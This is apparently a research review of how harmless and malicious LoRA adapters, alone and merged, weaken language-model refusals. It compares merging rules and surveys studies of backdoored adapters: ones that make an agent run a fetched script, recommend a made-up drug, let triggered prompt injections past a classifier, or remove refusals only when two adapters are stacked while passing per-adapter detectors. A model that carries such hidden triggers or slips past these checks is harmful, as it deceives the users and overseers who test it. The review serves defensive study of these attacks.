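The difference in scoring is a stronger candidate. Counting every answer that isn't a refusal as compliance gives a higher figure than counting only the answers Llama Guard classifies as unsafe, and a model fine-tuned on math may well produce answers that neither refuse nor help anyone do harm. How much of the gap this explains is unknown, because nobody has scored the same answers both ways.

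A difference in scoring better explains a disagreement about Llama 1B. Fraser and colleagues, who used the SORRY-Bench judge, found that damage grew or stayed level with more epochs, while the 2026 study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that it usually shrank. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues applied the SORRY-Bench judge to their own Llama 1B adapters, they too saw the share of requests fulfilled rise overall. The two teams share three authors and work at the same institution, so different research traditions are unlikely to be the reason.

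Training settings matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Qi and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples behind each update. Larger learning rates and smaller batches generally did more damage. If that held everywhere, the 2026 study would have found the worst damage, because its learning rate was 0.0002, ten times the rate Fraser and colleagues used, and its batches had 16 examples against their 64.

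Multiplying the number of updates by the learning rate gives a rough measure of how far each group trained. On Alpaca, the 2026 study made about 797 updates per epoch (12,750 examples in batches of 16). Fraser and colleagues made about 1,143 updates over all five epochs, at a tenth of the learning rate. By this measure, one epoch in the 2026 study was more than six times as much training as their whole run. If refusals weaken early in training and recover later, the runs with less training may have stopped before any recovery began. This is a guess from the published settings, and it ignores other differences between the runs. Asif and Amiri's runs can't be compared this way because their description of the setup gives neither a learning rate nor a number of epochs.

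The fall in the unsafe rate could mean that refusals have returned or that the model has lost some of its general ability. Qi and colleagues also found that extra epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily increase harm, and they suspected that an overtrained model gets worse at answering harmful requests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues say that the mechanism is not yet clear.

Differences between models probably explain some of the rest. Before training, Llama 2 gave the most harmful kind of answer to only 0.3% of requests, so it could hardly improve, while Qwen 4B started at 27% unsafe and could improve much more. The format of the data clearly matters for the one-letter tasks. It may matter elsewhere too, since Fraser and colleagues cite work by He and colleagues (2024) in which lists, bullet points and mathematical formats tended to do the most harm. But format can't explain why two groups got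 such different results from the same math problems.

A small experiment could settle much of this by training one GSM8K adapter for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, saving it after every epoch, and using both kinds of judge to score each saved version's responses to both sets of requests. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that a harmless adapter can weaken refusals, sometimes severely, but not an estimate of how much it typically does. The better-documented study suggests that the lasting effect is often small for recent 8B models.

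### From laboratory adapters to downloaded ones

Laboratory adapters provide good evidence about causes because the researcher knows the base model, the data and every setting, and can change one of them at a time. Fraser and colleagues did this by substituting the model's own answers. Ding similarly used a benign coding adapter as a control in the study of colluding adapters.

These experiments are much weaker evidence about a particular file on a hub. Researchers mostly reuse a few standard datasets, but people who publish adapters don't have to. The settings file lists the adapter's rank and the layers it changes, but a downloader learns the dataset, the learning rate and the number of epochs only if the maker describes them. Even with the complete recipe, training and testing a copy could give a misleading picture of the original, since the two Llama adapters that fulfilled 73% and 82%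 of harmful requests came from the same recipe.

A downloader can't fully rely on an adapter's published training data either, even if the maker is honest about it. Qi and colleagues wrote ten training examples that contained no toxic language and passed both OpenAI's moderation tool and their own GPT-4 judge. Training on them raised Llama 2's harmful compliance rate from 0% to 72.1% and GPT-3.5 Turbo's to 87.3%. Someone skimming the examples for offensive material would probably have approved them.

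Testing the downloaded adapter itself avoids these problems, but it can miss a backdoor, which is hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Qi and colleagues built a backdoored version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2% of ordinary harmful requests and 63.3% of those containing the trigger. The original model's rate was 1.8%, so the backdoored model would have looked almost as safe in a refusal test without the trigger.

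Even for an adapter without a backdoor, a downloader should read a sample of the answers to check the judge, and should repeat the test. Fraser and colleagues sent one fine-tuned Llama model the same request for an insult aimed at Asian students more than once, at the same settings. The model scolded the user and refused in one answer, and wrote the insult in another.

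## Experiments with several harmless adapters at once

A single harmless adapter can weaken refusals, and how much depends on the model, the training and the judge. When a user stacks several adapters, the result also depends on the rule that combines their weight changes. Researchers have mostly evaluated these rules by how well the combined model keeps its skills. Few have counted refusals, and most of those who did were merging whole models rather than adapters.

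### Four rules applied to the same numbers

Suppose two adapters change the same six weights of a model. Their changes, with invented numbers in thousandths, are:

- first adapter: (8, −6, 1, 5, 2, −1)
- second adapter: (4, 3, 6, −1, 1, −2)

The plain sum adds the two lists entry by entry. Both adapters raise the first weight, for a total increase of 12. They change the second weight in opposite directions, for a net decrease of 3.

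Uniform scaling multiplies each adapter's weight change by the same factor before adding them. Researchers call this task arithmetic, after the "task vector", which is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the original weights. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector is ΔW. A factor of one half gives the average of the changes when there are two adapters, but twice the average when there are four.

TIES first keeps the largest entries of each list, here the largest half, and sets the rest to zero. This leaves (8, −6, 0, 5, 0, 0) and (4, 3, 6, 0, 0, 0). For each weight, it then picks the sign with the larger total. The second weight has −6 against +3, so TIES picks minus and discards the 3. Finally, it averages the remaining nonzero entries for each weight. The first weight moves by 6, the average of 8 and 4, and the second by −6, its only remaining entry.

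DARE randomly sets each entry to zero with a fixed probability, here one half, and scales up the remaining entries to compensate, here by two. Then it adds the lists. In one possible draw, the first adapter becomes (0, −12, 0, 10, 4, 0) and the second becomes (8, 0, 12, 0, 0, −4). Many draws would average out to the plain sum, but a user gets only one draw. Some software applies DARE first and then TIES, a combination called DARE-TIES.

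| Rule | Combined change | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (12, −3, 7, 4, 3, −3) | 15.4 |
| Uniform scaling by ½ | (6, −1.5, 3.5, 2, 1.5, −1.5) | 7.7 |
| TIES, keeping half | (6, −6, 6, 5, 0, 0) | 11.5 |
| DARE, dropping half (one draw) | (8, −12, 12, 10, 4, −4) | 22.0 |

A change's length, a common measure of its total size, is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. DARE's result is the longest, and this isn't due to chance in the draw, because doubling the entries it keeps adds more to the squared length than dropping the others removes. The expected squared length is 434 for DARE, against 236 for the plain sum.

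None of the four rules takes into account what a weight does, so they treat a weight that matters for refusals like any other weight of the same size.

### What stacking does to ordinary skills

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public adapters into Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Other people had trained the adapters for math, programming, general language tasks and medicine. The researchers tested the merged model on 1,319 math problems from GSM8K, 164 programming problems from HumanEval, and 500 harder math problems from the MATH collection.

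| Rule | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Plain sum | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Uniform scaling by ½ | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |

Summing the adapters' weight changes without scaling lowered scores by 10.5 points on GSM8K and 18.3 on HumanEval. Halving every weight change brought GSM8K back to the level of the model without adapters, but HumanEval stayed 6.7 points below it. That gap is only about 11 problems, so part of it could be chance, but the 18.3-point drop is too large to explain that way.

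The researchers also tested adapters alone, which shows whether stacking did extra harm. On GSM8K, the math adapter alone lowered the score by 4.7 points and the general language adapter by 5.3, while the medical adapter raised it by 1.6. In a later run with newer test software, the code adapter alone lowered the score by 2.2. These changes add up to a loss of 10.6 points, almost exactly what the plain sum of the adapters lost. In the later run, the full stack lost 9.2 points. Both losses are close to what the separate effects predict, so there is no sign of a large interaction, but a small one could go unnoticed because each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points.

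Adding up the adapters' separate effects also fails to predict their combined effect on Mistral 7B Instruct. Aharon and colleagues found that a math adapter alone raised the model's GSM8K score by 2.9 points and a general language adapter alone lowered it by 13.3. These changes add up to a loss of 10.4 points, but merging the two adapters by plain summation lowered the score by only 5.1. For HumanEval on Llama, the researchers tested only the code adapter by itself, which lowered the score by 3.0 points, so it is unknown how much of the 18.3-point loss came from combining the adapters.

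The plain sum's GSM8K score also fell from 68.5% to 65.1%, 62.9% and then 61.5% as the researchers added the code, math, general language and medical adapters in turn. With halved changes, the score stayed between 68.3% and 70.7%.

An adapter's size was a poor predictor of how much damage it did. The math adapter's change had a length of 16.6 and the general language adapter's had a length of 1.1, yet they lowered the GSM8K score by about the same amount. Overlap between the adapters also explained little of the damage. When Aharon and colleagues removed from each new adapter the part that shared directions with those already merged, the score rose only from 61.5% to 63.5%. Adding a fifth adapter, made for the older Llama 3, did far more harm than stacking the first four, cutting the score from 61.5% to 38.1%. This was a case of base-model mismatch, which the same researchers also looked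 for in an audit of public adapters.

Aharon and colleagues point out that halving looks better here than it might elsewhere. None of the four adapters clearly improved GSM8K on its own, so there was little improvement to lose when halving pulled the model back toward its original weights. On Mistral, where the math adapter did help, the halved merge scored 49.2%, compared with 52.7% for that adapter alone. Lowering the factor from 0.5 to 0.3 reduced Llama's GSM8K score to 67.5% but raised its HumanEval score to 59.8%.

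Aharon and colleagues did not measure refusals. GSM8K is a useful comparison because solving its math problems, like refusing, is an ability the base model already had and the user wants to keep. But a math score adds up results on individual problems, and refusals may not decline in the same way or be preserved by the same rule.

### Why an unaligned member matters

Safety results on merging are easy to misread because researchers merge different things. Write P for the pretrained weights, S for the change made by refusal training, and D₁ and D₂ for the changes made by training on two ordinary tasks. Averaging an aligned model with one that never had refusal training gives

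½(P + S) + ½(P + D₁) = P + ½S + ½D₁

Half of the refusal training is gone. Averaging two task models that both started from the aligned model gives

½(P + S + D₁) + ½(P + S + D₂) = P + S + ½D₁ + ½D₂

All of S remains here, as it does when adapters are stacked on an aligned base (P + S + D₁ + D₂). The merge doesn't dilute the refusal training, but the model's refusals can still weaken because D₁ and D₂ may counteract S.

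Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, measured the effect of dilution alone. They blended the pretrained and instruction-trained versions of the same model in nine proportions to try to make its confidence better match its accuracy. They also tested each blend on ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer. Gemma 3 12B scored 86.4 with its instruction-trained weights and 43.2 with its pretrained ones. A blend with 90% instruction-trained weights scored 58.2, so a 10% dilution removed about two thirds of the gain. Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 82.8 to 58.1, slightly below its pretrained score of 60.3.

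The blended Gemma followed instructions almost as well as before, scoring 76.2% on a standard test compared with 77.1%, so that test alone would not have revealed the change. Qwen's score on the same test dropped from 71.4% to 56.8%. ToxiGen measures toxic text, not refusals, so the figures show only that one safety behavior can disappear much faster than the weights change.

The best known result on merging with unaligned models comes from a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues, subtitled "One bad model spoils the bunch". According to Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*, it showed that a single misaligned member can dominate the merged model's safety behavior while its task scores barely change. Later accounts disagree on whether the paper also found harm from merging only safe models. Roy and colleagues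 write that merging produced misaligned models even when every member was safe by itself. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, describe the finding as one about mixing a misaligned model with aligned ones, which also fits the subtitle. On that reading, it is little evidence about stacks of harmless adapters.

A member that doesn't refuse does not always determine how the combined model behaves. Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Gemma 3 1B Instruct in two ways. One version learned to refuse jailbreaks, which are harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals, and it refused 88.0% of them. The other learned to label how harmful a medical prompt is, and it refused only 0.8% of the jailbreaks. This doesn't mean it gave harmful help, since it was trained to answer with labels.

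The researchers merged the two versions at equal weight by four methods: linear averaging, a close variant of it, TIES and DARE-TIES. The merged models refused between 81.1% and 85.3% of the jailbreaks. Their accuracy at labeling harm fell to at most 12.9%, from 77.0% before merging. They also refused between 19% and 27% of harmless prompts, compared with 7% for the original model.

Choudhary and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the size of the weight changes. The refusal version's changes were four to five times as large in every layer, and its sign prevailed in 73.5% of the cases where signs conflicted. When they retrained it on about 9,000 examples instead of 262,000, its changes shrank and its refusal rate fell to 77.0%. Merging with DARE-TIES then produced a model that refused 29.2% of the jailbreaks, about the same as the original model's 28.7%. The other three merging methods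 gave refusal rates between 58.8% and 69.2%. Because the smaller dataset also made the refusal version refuse less often, the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of smaller weight changes from the effect of weaker refusal training.

If size also determines the outcome in an adapter stack, TIES could favor whichever adapter makes the largest changes, regardless of its effect on refusals. In the Llama stack, that would be the math adapter, whose change was about ten times as large as any other adapter's.

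### Merges in which every member was aligned

There is less evidence on combinations of harmless components. As a control in their study of attacks, *A Single Suffix to Break Them All*, Zhe, Tan and colleagues (2026) merged pairs of task models built on six aligned chat models, using datasets such as Alpaca and GSM8K. The merged models complied with 0.0% of plainly worded harmful requests.

Two other groups compared merging rules while testing repair methods. Roy and colleagues merged safety-tuned models with task models from five families, and their method, AlignMerge, did better than TIES on toxicity and on alignment as rated by a language model. In *SafeMERGE* (2025), which repairs a fine-tuned model by merging some of its layers with a safer model's, plain averaging gave about the same results with and without DARE. TIES improved safety for Llama 2 after GSM8K training but gave worse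 results in the other experiments, and in some of them it increased harmful answers. TIES had the best GSM8K score in the four-adapter stack, so a merging rule's skill scores may not reliably predict its effect on safety.

### The closest tests on LoRA adapters

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Skills Meet Safety*, came closest to testing how an adapter's strength affects refusals. They merged a harmless math LoRA adapter into three aligned models, using four merging methods and five strengths from 0.2 to 1.0. They gave each merged model 400 plainly worded requests from HarmBench and counted an answer as harmful only if both HarmBench's classifier and Llama Guard 3 labeled it unsafe. For comparison, they did the same with a publicly available model whose refusals someone had deliberately removed.

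| Model | No merge | With the math adapter | With the uncensored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20% | Below 20% at every strength, lowest 9% | Rose with strength to 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 17% | Below 17% at every strength, lowest 7% | Rose with strength to 54% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 48% | Above 48% | Above 48% |

On Mistral, the two merges were nearly indistinguishable, with rates between 51% and 65%. The improvement on Qwen and Llama is probably not real, because Ma and colleagues inspected the answers and found that it came largely from how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. The math adapter seems to have done no visible harm to two models with fairly strong refusals and some harm to one that already complied with almost half the requests.

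An automated search for wording that gets past refusals gave similar results for Qwen. On a sample of 50 requests, the search raised the unmerged model's harmful compliance rate from 24% to 48%. It also raised the rates of the models with the math adapter, which reached 28% to 38%.

Ma and colleagues merged one skill at a time, so they didn't test a stack. All four merging methods gave rates within 3.5 points of one another, but this comparison is limited because TIES is designed to resolve conflicts between weight changes and DARE to reduce interference between adapters, and neither problem arises with only one adapter.

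Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, do report a safety figure for a stack of LoRA adapters. Their set has five, for math, code, science, general instructions and safety. They measure how much of an adapter's improvement survives the merge:

retention = (merged score − base score) / (score with the adapter alone − base score)

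Under direct averaging, the safety adapter kept 58.3% of its improvement, the least of the five adapters. The math adapter kept 71.4%. In a hypothetical case where a base model refuses 80% of harmful requests and the safety adapter raises that to 95%, keeping 58.3% of the gain would put the merged model at about 88.7%, still safer than the base. The figure therefore doesn't show that the four task adapters weakened the model's original refusals. The evidence is also weak, because Tang and colleagues say their numbers come from a simulator and pilot runs.

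No published study appears to have stacked ordinary adapters from a public hub and measured refusals. Ding counted refusals with several real adapters loaded together, but built those adapters to fail when combined. Studies that stacked community adapters tested skills but not safety, and the existing safety tests used whole models, single adapters, simulations or adapters made for an attack.

### Whether scaling protects refusals

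There is a good theoretical reason to expect scaling to help. If a factor λ multiplies both adapters' changes, the two-layer calculation becomes

(W₂ + λΔ₂)(W₁ + λΔ₁) = W₂W₁ + λ(W₂Δ₁ + Δ₂W₁) + λ²Δ₂Δ₁

Scaling the adapters by λ = ½ halves each one's separate effect and reduces their interaction to a quarter. If real refusals have a threshold, as in the earlier three-adapter example, scaling could protect them even better than it protects math scores.

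Scaling every adapter by the same fixed factor doesn't limit the total change, however. At half strength, four adapters add the equivalent of two at full strength, and ten add the equivalent of five. Averaging does limit it, since the average can't be larger than the largest single change in the stack, but each adapter in a stack of ten then works at a tenth of its strength. Users may find the adapters' skills too weak at that level and turn them up again.

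The most direct evidence that scaling works comes from single fine-tuned models. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) describes tests on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, which the researchers fine-tuned for reasoning and medical tasks. Llama had given harmful answers in three of 11 risk categories before fine-tuning, and afterwards it gave more in all 11. The researchers then merged each fine-tuned model with the version from before fine-tuning, which reduced harmful answers in most categories. If the merge is a simple weighted average, it does exactly what uniform scaling does:

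(1 − λ)W₀ + λ(W₀ + ΔW) = W₀ + λΔW

The results were less encouraging in Mistral 7B, where merging the math adapter left harmful compliance above the unmodified model's rate even at the lowest strength tested, 0.2. A model whose refusals are already weak may be close to complying with many harmful requests, so even a small change can make it comply.

ToxiGen scores collapsed after a 10% dilution of S, the refusal training. Scaling adapters leaves S unchanged, so this result doesn't show that small scaling factors for adapters are dangerous. It would be a mistake, though, to average a whole merged model with a pretrained one to weaken the effect of its adapters, because this would weaken the refusal training by the same factor.

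Scaling therefore probably reduces the harm from a stack, but nobody has shown that the factor that restores math scores also restores refusals. Aharon and colleagues published the names of their four adapters and a fingerprint of each file, so other researchers can load the same stack. Seven models would be enough for a first answer: the base, the base with each adapter alone, the plain sum and the halved sum. All seven would need the same judge and requests, including borderline ones.

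## Malicious adapters published as useful tools

An adapter made without malicious intent can weaken refusals by accident, but an attacker can weaken them on purpose and hide this behind a useful skill. The attacker trains an adapter that does a real job, such as answering medical questions, builds a backdoor into it and uploads it to a hub with an ordinary description. Anyone who loads the adapter for its advertised skill also gets the backdoor without knowing it.

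Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue in *LoRATK* that adapters suit attackers better than complete models do. Few people would download a stranger's complete model when Meta and Qwen offer well-tested ones. An adapter is quick to download and easy to try, and it offers a skill that the tested models lack. People also tend to run adapters on their own machines, where no company monitors the output or steps in when something goes wrong.

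### What the attacker needs and what the user sees

Dong, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *The Philosopher's Stone*, built disguised adapters with a single consumer graphics card and paid OpenAI less than $20 per dataset for help with the training text. They assumed that an attacker can't see what users type or change how the users' software generates text. The attacker only has to guess what kind of request users will make, which the adapter's advertised purpose largely reveals.

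In one demonstration, a LLaMA model with 33 billion weights acted as an assistant that could run commands on a computer. The attack aimed to make it fetch and run a script, a harmless stand-in for malware, when a user asked it to install a program. The most effective adapter succeeded on 86% of 100 rewordings of that request written by GPT-3.5, and the hidden command never appeared in response to 100 unrelated requests. Five other versions of the adapter succeeded in 23% to 64% of cases, and a similar attempt to make an assistant send phishing emails failed with most versions.

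Another adapter, for answering medical questions in Chinese, recommended a made-up drug in more than 92.5% of its answers to questions containing the trigger. Testing whether the model refuses harmful requests would not have caught this, because the questions were harmless.

An attacker can backdoor a popular adapter without the data used to train it. In *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025) made backdoored copies of six public adapters using only their weights, settings and public documentation. The originals handled text classification, chat, medical questions, the masking of personal information, satirical news in Russian and database queries. The copies responded to the trigger about as often as adapters made by earlier methods. On four of the six, the hidden behavior appeared on ordinary inputs 50% to 70% less often than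 with those methods. This relative reduction doesn't show how rare such appearances became, but they are probably a user's best chance of noticing the backdoor.

A person can't spot a backdoor by reading an adapter's millions of weights, but researchers have built detectors that look for statistical signs of one.

### Why a good task score proves nothing about safety

The clearest example comes from *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Lelle trained adapters for Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct to recognize prompt injections, which are texts that try to take over an AI system by inserting new instructions. A clean adapter and a backdoored one both labeled 95.7% of 116 test prompts correctly and caught 91.7% of the injections. When Lelle added the backdoor's trigger to the 60 injections in the test, the backdoored adapter labeled all of them harmless, while the clean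 adapter labeled one harmless.

A task score is an average over the inputs in the test, and an ordinary test contains no trigger. If the trigger turns up in a share p of ordinary inputs, the chance that a test of n inputs contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one input in 100,000 contains the trigger, a test of 1,840 inputs has a 1.8% chance of including it, and a test of 18,400 inputs has a 17% chance. The same calculation applies to a refusal test made up of ordinary harmful requests.

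A backdoored adapter can even score higher than a clean one. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the *LoRATK* work, tested coding adapters for Llama 2 7B. The model passed 17.4% of a set of programming problems without an adapter and 19.8% with a clean one. With an adapter that also made it hostile toward a particular politician, it passed 22.0%, and its answers about that politician fell from 73 to 30 on a 100-point positivity scale. With another adapter, it inserted an unrelated company's name into 85% of answers on one topic and passed 19.4% of the problems. The differences in coding scores are small enough to be due to chance, so a user comparing the three adapters by score would have had no reason to avoid the two malicious ones.

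Human readers didn't do much better at spotting backdoored models. Dong and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to compare ordinary answers from clean and backdoored models. On a scale where 0.5 means equal quality, models with the two kinds of backdoored adapter scored 0.59 and 0.58, slightly better than their clean counterparts. The volunteers also tried to pick out the model under attack, with results of 0.41 and 0.43, where 0.5 means the two models were indistinguishable.

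### Hidden behavior carried into other people's adapters

An attacker can train a hidden behavior once, merge it into adapters that other people have published, and upload the results as new adapters. The merged adapters keep the usefulness of the originals, and the attacker avoids the work of training a separate disguised adapter for every skill that users might want.

Merging doesn't always preserve a backdoor. Dong and colleagues merged adapters that had ordinary backdoors with four sets of weight changes made by other people, on three sizes of LLaMA. After merging, the hidden behavior appeared in 0% to 92% of answers to prompts with the trigger, depending on the combination and the type of backdoor. Their own method, designed for merging, kept the rate between 80% and 100% in all 12 combinations. A user who stacks a malicious adapter with harmless ones may therefore weaken its backdoor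 by chance, but can't count on this if the attacker planned for merging.

Liu, Zhong and colleagues tested merging on a wider range of skills, with three hidden behaviors: answering harmful requests, giving hostile answers and refusing ordinary requests. The table gives the results for the method they recommend, averaged over the variants they tested.

| Model and skill | Score with the original adapter | Score after merging | Hidden behavior when triggered |
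|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, commonsense reasoning | 87.5% | 84.7% | 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, medical questions | 65.0% | 62.5% | 98.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, programming | 43.7% | 34.0% | 99.6% |
| Mistral 7B, commonsense reasoning | 86.2% | 85.7% | 72.6% |
| Mistral 7B, medical questions | 60.0% | 57.5% | 99.4% |
| Mistral 7B, programming | 34.3% | 26.3% | 99.4% |

On reasoning and medical questions, the merged adapters lost less than three points. Llama without any adapter scored 70.4% on commonsense reasoning, so the merged adapters kept most of the benefit that would attract a user. On programming, they lost more than a fifth of the original score on both models, and someone who compared the copy with the original might well have noticed. The researchers ran each experiment once and used different trigger arrangements for the two models, so small differences between rows mean little.

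Other ways of adding the backdoor had different drawbacks. New Llama adapters trained on a skill and the hidden behavior together averaged 87.4% on commonsense reasoning and showed the hidden behavior in 99.7% of cases. But an attacker would have to repeat that training for every skill, and on programming these adapters scored only 16.9%. Training finished adapters further to add the backdoor cut the commonsense score to 41.3%. A simpler form of merging kept it at 85.9% but produced the hidden behavior in only 55.3% of cases. *JailbreakLoRA*, a paper on the same threat, also describes this tension between the attack and the useful tasks, whose goals are largely unrelated and tend to interfere with each other in training.

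### How far refusals fell, and on which inputs

Hostile answers and made-up drugs don't show how a disguised adapter affects refusals. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, reproduced the *LoRATK* attack on two small instruction-trained models, each with two trigger arrangements. It tested skill with 3,270 true-or-false questions and refusals with 99 jailbreak prompts. It counted refusals by searching for stock phrases.

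| Model | Accuracy before merging | Accuracy after merging | Refusals before merging | Refusals after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | 73.4% | 72.4–72.5% | 98–99% | 9–10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.2% | 72.0–72.1% | 0–2% | 4–5% |

Qwen went from refusing nearly all of the 99 prompts to refusing nine or ten, while its accuracy changed by about one point. This result is the strongest evidence that a merged adapter can remove refusals without visibly damaging a skill.

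This doesn't mean that Qwen with this adapter would answer 90% of all harmful requests. The survey doesn't explicitly state whether the 99 prompts contained the trigger. They probably did, because the refusal rates for the two trigger arrangements differed slightly even before merging, which would be odd if both used identical prompts. But the difference is only one or two prompts, and randomness in the answers could also explain it.

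Li and colleagues report no refusal rate for the merged model on prompts without the trigger, so a user cannot tell from their results whether an ordinary refusal test would expose the adapter. The test would expose it only if refusals also fell sharply when the trigger was absent.

In a different experiment in the survey, Li and colleagues used a variant of LoRA to train a backdoor into the same two models, then gave them 50 harmful requests with and without the trigger. Llama complied with 82% of the requests and Qwen with 56% when the trigger was present, and neither complied with any when it was absent. Qi and colleagues' backdoored GPT-3.5 Turbo behaved similarly, looking almost as safe as the original until the trigger appeared. The adapters in Li and colleagues' experiment had no advertised skill to preserve, so the results show that a backdoor can leave ordinary refusals intact, but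 not that this holds for a merged adapter that is also useful.

The Llama row in the table provides almost no evidence about the attack. Llama had refused at most two of the 99 prompts before merging, so the survey's attack success rate of 95% to 96% mostly reflects the model's behavior before the attack. Li and colleagues attribute the low refusal rate to a weak safety baseline, but the same model refused 74% and 82% of harmful requests in two of their other experiments. The jailbreak prompts may be much harder to refuse than plain requests, or the harmless task adapter may already have weakened the model's refusals.

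One of the *LoRATK* results has the same problem. After a simple merge, Llama 3.1 8B showed the refusal-removing behavior on 98.0% of prompts with the trigger, but that rate is hard to interpret unless the model refused those prompts before the merge.

### Inputs that resemble the trigger

Users rarely type an attacker's exact phrase, so a backdoor's danger depends partly on how much similar wording also triggers it. Lelle studied this with the prompt-injection classifier, whose trigger cited one document in a series of technical standards. Citing other documents in the same series also triggered the backdoor 96% of the time on average. Citations in the same format to other series of standards worked only 17% of the time. The adapter had learned to respond to a key word, and the citation's format mattered little.

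The pattern changed with the model and the trigger. On Llama 3.2 1B, the hidden behavior became tied to a common word at the start of the same phrase. Openings that began with that word triggered it 90% of the time, compared with 5% for other openings. With a different trigger on the Qwen model, the adapter responded to a combination of several words. Some reworded versions of the trigger still activated the behavior, but none of the other kinds of phrase in Lelle's test did.

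These differences affect how many people a backdoor harms by accident and how likely it is to be discovered. A backdoor tied to a common word would go off often in normal use, and someone might notice the odd answers. One that needs several particular words would almost never go off by chance, and a tester trying plausible phrases could easily miss it. Testers can't know in advance which kind an adapter contains.

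Lelle's adapters mislabel prompts rather than lose refusals, so the results may not carry over directly to chat models. The Llama finding is also based on only a few adapters. Two of the three backdoored adapters responded to the trigger at least 88% of the time, and the third responded only 30% of the time.

### From the laboratory to a real hub

The success rates in these studies describe what happens after someone has loaded the adapter and entered the trigger. A rough count of the people harmed would be

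downloads × share of users who enter the trigger × rate at which the hidden behavior appears

As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 people download an adapter, 2% of them enter the trigger and the attack works 95% of the time, it affects 19 people. The share of users who enter the trigger can be much larger when the attacker supplies it. If a company used Lelle's classifier to protect its own AI system, anyone who knew the trigger phrase could add it to a malicious prompt and get past the check.

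The first factor is the least certain. Dong and colleagues argue that a better adapter would attract more downloads, but they couldn't test this because, as an ethical precaution, they put nothing harmful into public projects. An attacker would also have to compete with the harmless original that the malicious adapter copies.

The models were also small. Most had between 1 and 14 billion weights, and the largest was the 33-billion-weight LLaMA, a pretrained model from 2023. Attacks didn't always transfer between models. When Li and colleagues tried to reproduce a published backdoor for AI agents on models of 1 to 4 billion weights, LoRA training could not implant it effectively, so they had to retrain all the weights.

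The researchers built all of these malicious adapters themselves, and there is little evidence of real cases. Dong and colleagues reported their findings to Hugging Face and, on the company's recommendation, examined the projects reported on a vulnerability platform, where they found no report of a Trojan adapter. They checked only one platform at one time, and users of an adapter whose backdoor has never been triggered would have nothing to report.

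## Adapters that are safe alone and unsafe together

A disguised adapter like those in the *LoRATK* experiments contains the whole attack in one file, so testing that file with the right trigger would reveal the hidden behavior. Ding divided the attack between two adapters instead. The model keeps refusing harmful requests with either one loaded alone, but its refusals collapse when a user loads both. It then answers plainly worded harmful requests from anybody, without a trigger.

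### Either adapter alone, then both

Ding made two adapters for each of three chat models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B), one for writing in the style of Shakespeare and one for math. Ding then measured each model's harmful compliance with no adapter, with each adapter alone and with both at full weight.

On AdvBench, none of the six adapters led to an unsafe answer when loaded alone, according to both Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's classifier. With both of its adapters loaded, Qwen had a harmful compliance rate of 100% according to Llama Guard and 91.1% according to HarmBench's classifier. The rate for both Gemma and Llama was 98.2% according to Llama Guard, and 80.4% and 83.9% respectively according to HarmBench's classifier.

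A score of 0% on AdvBench doesn't rule out a low rate of unsafe answers. Every AdvBench percentage in the results is a whole number of 56ths, so the test probably had 56 requests. An adapter that made the model answer 5% of harmful requests would still have about a 6% chance of scoring 0% on a test of that size.

HarmBench is a better test than AdvBench, because the adapters were made using other AdvBench requests. Each cell below gives Llama Guard's figure first, then the HarmBench classifier's.

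| Model | No adapter | Style adapter | Math adapter | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 25.0% / 3.1% | 25.3% / 4.6% | 17.6% / 1.5% | 90.4% / 47.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 31.5% / 11.5% | 34.6% / 10.5% | 19.8% / 4.0% | 95.3% / 68.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 26.4% / 5.6% | 16.0% / 0.9% | 21.6% / 1.6% | 90.4% / 60.5% |

A single adapter never raised the rate by more than 3.1 points and usually lowered it, but the two together raised it by 45 to 65 points.

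Loading both adapters changed little else. Each model's score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, stayed within one point of its original score, and the models refused at most 1.9% of everyday instructions, so someone using the pair for ordinary work would see nothing wrong. The adapters also worked roughly as described. On Llama, the style adapter cut perplexity on Shakespearean text from 15.9 to 5.6, and the math adapter cut it on math problems from 3.5 to 2.0. Lower perplexity is weaker evidence of skill than solving more problems, and Ding gives no problem-solving scores.

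Per-adapter checks, including detectors that examine an adapter's weights, passed these adapters.

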